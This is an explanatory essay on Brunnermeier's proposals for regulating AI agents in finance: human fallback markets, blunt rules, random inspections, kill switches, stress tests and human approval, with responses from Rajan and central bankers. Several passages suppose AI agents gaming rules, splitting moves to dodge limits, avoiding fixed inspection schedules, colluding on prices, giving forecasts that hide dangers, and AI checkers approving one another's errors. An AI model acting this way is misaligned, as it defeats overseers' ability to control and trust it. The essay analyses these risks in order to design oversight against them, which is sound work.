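Lucas warned that patterns observed under an old policy may not hold under a new one. Brunnermeier writes that AI agents worsen this problem in two ways when they make the decisions. First, the patterns become less stable, because AI agents adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do. Second, the usual remedy is to work out why people act as they do, and this fails for an AI agent because its objectives are in its learned parameters, where nobody can yet read them.

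For example, if dock employers let AI agents handle staffing, dismissals may no longer depend on the cost of training a new crew or any other cost the forecaster can name. A new prompt or a software update could change them.

AI employers are easier to forecast than human managers in one respect, because software can be copied. The overseer could show a copy of a staffing agent a thousand imaginary departures and count the dismissals, which is impossible with a human manager. Brunnermeier accepts that tests across systems and versions are useful, but warns against assuming that results from one policy will carry over to another.

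Prices also become harder to interpret. A buyer can infer from a rise in the price of tin that tin is scarcer only if the buyer has some idea why other people are paying more. If AI traders set the price for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the buyer learns less from it. An overseer who watches warehouse rents for early signs of trouble would have the same problem if AI agents negotiated most of the leases. Brunnermeier expects human traders in financial markets to be less willing to buy during an unexplained fall, so prices would swing further.

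### Separate markets with a human fallback

Brunnermeier's main structural remedy is to split markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue malfunctions, people can still trade in the slow one. Like watertight compartments in a ship, the split is meant to limit the damage from a failure, and it requires no forecast of what the AI agents will do.

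Splitting one big market into separate venues makes it harder to find a buyer and spreads risk less widely. The split also won't contain a crash if the same firms can trade the same shares in both venues. They will buy where the price is lower and sell where it is higher, so a crash in one will quickly reach the other.

The grocery chain could apply the idea by leaving a fifth of its freight to human managers who use no AI. If they spend $100 per container and the AI spends $80, the average cost is $84, or 5% more than with the AI alone. If the AI fails, a fifth of the deliveries should continue, and the managers can try to take on more.

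Brunnermeier notes that expertise fades without use, so managers kept on standby to save money could lose theirs. Central banks face a similar problem with cash, because the network of cash machines and depots shrinks as people switch to digital payments. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked. A fallback is therefore more reliable if people use it every day, although this requires continuous funding.

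### Blunt rules

In recent decades, regulators have made their rules steadily more detailed to permit useful risks and block harmful ones. Brunnermeier thinks this is a losing strategy against AI agents that understand the system better than the regulator, because they can exploit every extra detail. He prefers simple, strict rules, though he admits that they "tax good and bad risk alike".

He cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know all the ways a worker could do a job. Under Carroll's assumptions, paying the worker a fixed share of the output best protects the employer against the worst case. Suppose the employer knows of one method, which produces 100 and requires effort that the worker counts as a loss of 25. With a half share, the worker receives 50, for a net gain of 25. The worker will switch to an unknown method only if it leaves them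 at least as well off, so their half of its output must average at least 25. The employer receives the other half, and so also averages at least 25 whichever method the worker uses.

However, the guarantee covers only output, so an AI could meet it even if the fishermen lose their cold store. To limit side effects, the overseer needs a rule about the action itself, such as refusing any move that takes away more than a tenth of a port's freight. The limit should apply to total withdrawals over several years, or the AI could get around it by splitting a large move into small ones.

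Suppose 100 proposed moves would each save the chain $2 million, but ten of them would also do $30 million of damage each. Such a rule would block all 100, so the chain would lose the savings from the other 90.

| What the overseer does | Savings | Damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every move | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Follows an honest and accurate forecast | $180 million | $0 | +$180 million |
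| Follows a forecast that hides every danger | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |

If these are the only possibilities, following the forecast is better on average when the overseer is more than about 36% sure it is honest and accurate. If each harmful move did $200 million of damage, the overseer would need to be about 91% sure. Blunt rules therefore make most sense when the possible harm is very large, and may waste more than they save when it is small.

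Brunnermeier also draws on robust control, a method for picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that policy is to block every move. But the method requires a list of what could go wrong, and he concedes that nobody may be able to write one for an AI.

To deal with collusion between trading programs, he suggests basing liability on outcomes and putting the burden of proof on the traders. A regulator could then have acted on the German petrol stations' high margins without showing that their programs had learned to collude. But some firms would be liable for high margins that had an innocent cause.

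### Randomness that an AI cannot learn

Central banks have traditionally been vague about which troubled banks they would rescue, so that no bank could count on help. Brunnermeier expects this "constructive ambiguity" to stop working, because AI agents will infer the unwritten rule from past decisions. He concludes that only genuine randomness, within limits announced in advance, will stop the agents from predicting rescues.

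Inspections work well when they are random, because an AI that had worked out a fixed schedule could avoid every check. An overseer might have a lottery pick 10% of the AI's factual statements for checking, such as whether a named tenant has asked about a warehouse. If 20 statements are false, the lottery has an 88% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). The overseer has to pay for the inspections but doesn't need to believe any forecast.

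A lottery suits bank rescues less well. A central bank that let a lottery decide would sometimes have to refuse a bank whose collapse would harm millions of people. Brunnermeier writes that promises not to bail banks out aren't credible, and that rescues followed the troubles of 2008 and 2023. A promise to obey a lottery probably wouldn't be credible either.

### Kill switches and stress tests

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, since the crash of 1987. Brunnermeier thinks they have worked well because they give people time to understand what is happening. But AI traders could learn to exploit them, for instance by triggering a pause to keep rivals from trading.

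He has stronger doubts about kill switches that would turn off all AI trading. Many traders hold pairs of offsetting positions, and a sudden stop could leave them with only one half of a pair. It would also remove most of the buyers and sellers at the worst moment. According to the European Central Bank, trading algorithms based on machine learning already account for 60–70% of US share trading volume. Human traders couldn't replace them overnight, so a regulator might not dare to use the switch. A separate human market would make the threat more believable because essential trading could move there.

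Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that the Bank's research can explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

Brunnermeier also wants regulators' stress tests, which check whether banks would survive an imagined crisis, to cover the sudden failure or withdrawal of a widely used AI model. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival or older model and keep critical services running. The grocery chain could run a similar test by turning its AI off for a week and checking whether the shops still receive food. This would test the fallback directly, without anyone having to forecast how the AI would behave.

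Simulating markets run by AI is less conclusive, because the simulation is itself a kind of forecast. In experiments described by the ECB, programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like extreme bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. A regulator who had tested only one of the two would have misjudged the danger. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements is running with the British and German central banks, will observe language models as they manage portfolios in a simulated market. Its aims, according to the project poster, include finding out what makes the models act alike and whether they make a crisis worse.

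### People who approve what they cannot follow

Another option is to require a person's approval for every action above a certain size. Brunnermeier argues that a threshold set too high lets the AI act unchecked when it matters most, while one set too low leads people to approve everything without looking. If an AI makes 1,000 purchases a day, reviewing each day's purchases for three minutes each would take 50 hours. If nobody can understand an action, the person who approves it becomes liable for it without gaining any control over it.

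Evidence from current AI agents supports part of this worry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Supervisors also lose skills when a machine does most of the work, so they are least prepared when it fails, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

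Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating supervisors, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from programming, writing and older kinds of automation. An official who spends a month on one port request might do better than a programmer who clicks "approve" all day. But more time won't help if the AI's reasons are beyond human understanding.

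Regulators are beginning to accept that people can't check everything. Breeden says that relying on a person to supervise every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Koranyi and Canepa report that Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, sees the same difficulty for supervisors who have to assess loans granted by AI. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues find its approach ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people. The obligations for high-risk systems will not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

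### Responses from economists and central bankers

Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and says the benefits of AI probably outweigh the dangers. He studies extreme scenarios so that regulators can prepare for them, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Nobody has yet measured the gap between AI's understanding and society's, and he lists measuring it as a task for future research.

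The economist Raghuram Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, asks whether the contest is between people and AI, since both sides will have AI to help them. He also doubts that humans are much easier to explain or align. Banks already protect themselves against people they can't read by demanding collateral, and regulators limit how much any firm can borrow. In the port case, the chain could deposit money in advance to compensate workers and firms harmed by the move. That money would be available whatever the AI forecast, but somebody would have to decide how much to deposit and which losses the move had caused.

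Rajan is more worried that many AI systems will act alike, as automatic selling programs did in the crash of 1987. As an informal test, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got quite different verses, which is very weak evidence about how they would trade in a panic. He also points out that Brunnermeier's advice to make AI models easy to swap would reduce dependence on a few companies but could make the models more alike, so that they fail together. He concludes that changes in policy "require more experience and debate".

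Central bankers at the symposium were interested but showed little urgency. Saphir of Reuters reports that Susan Collins of the Boston Fed welcomed papers that set out "stark alternatives", but that most of the discussion was about more immediate problems. According to Breeden, trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. But Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents in some way, and the Bank of England says in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it expects the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

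A more basic objection is that people may eventually be able to explain what they cannot explain now. Experts did come to understand move 37, and Brunnermeier cites research finding that people played better and more original Go after AlphaGo's success. Rajan notes that researchers may learn to read AI models' internal workings. However, the rules of Go stayed the same while experts studied the move. A port economy and the AI will both keep changing, so an explanation that arrives in five years may no longer describe either.

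Other AIs could also translate or check the AI's reasoning sooner than people can. Brunnermeier thinks this could narrow the gap if the checkers are different enough from each other. Suppose each checker misses 20% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, a panel of five will miss only 0.03% of those errors. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the panel will miss about 10%, and adding a hundred similar checkers will barely help. The checkers might also learn to approve one another's mistakes.

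Brunnermeier proposes that no company should release an AI model until the regulator has a more capable one. This would help when the regulator can verify what its AI finds, such as a false lease in the chain's records. When nobody can verify a forecast, the overseer would have two AIs they cannot read instead of one. If the regulator's AI estimates a 12% risk at the port and the chain's AI estimates 5%, the disagreement is a good reason to delay the move. If both estimates are 5%, the overseer still has to decide whether to trust the regulator's AI.
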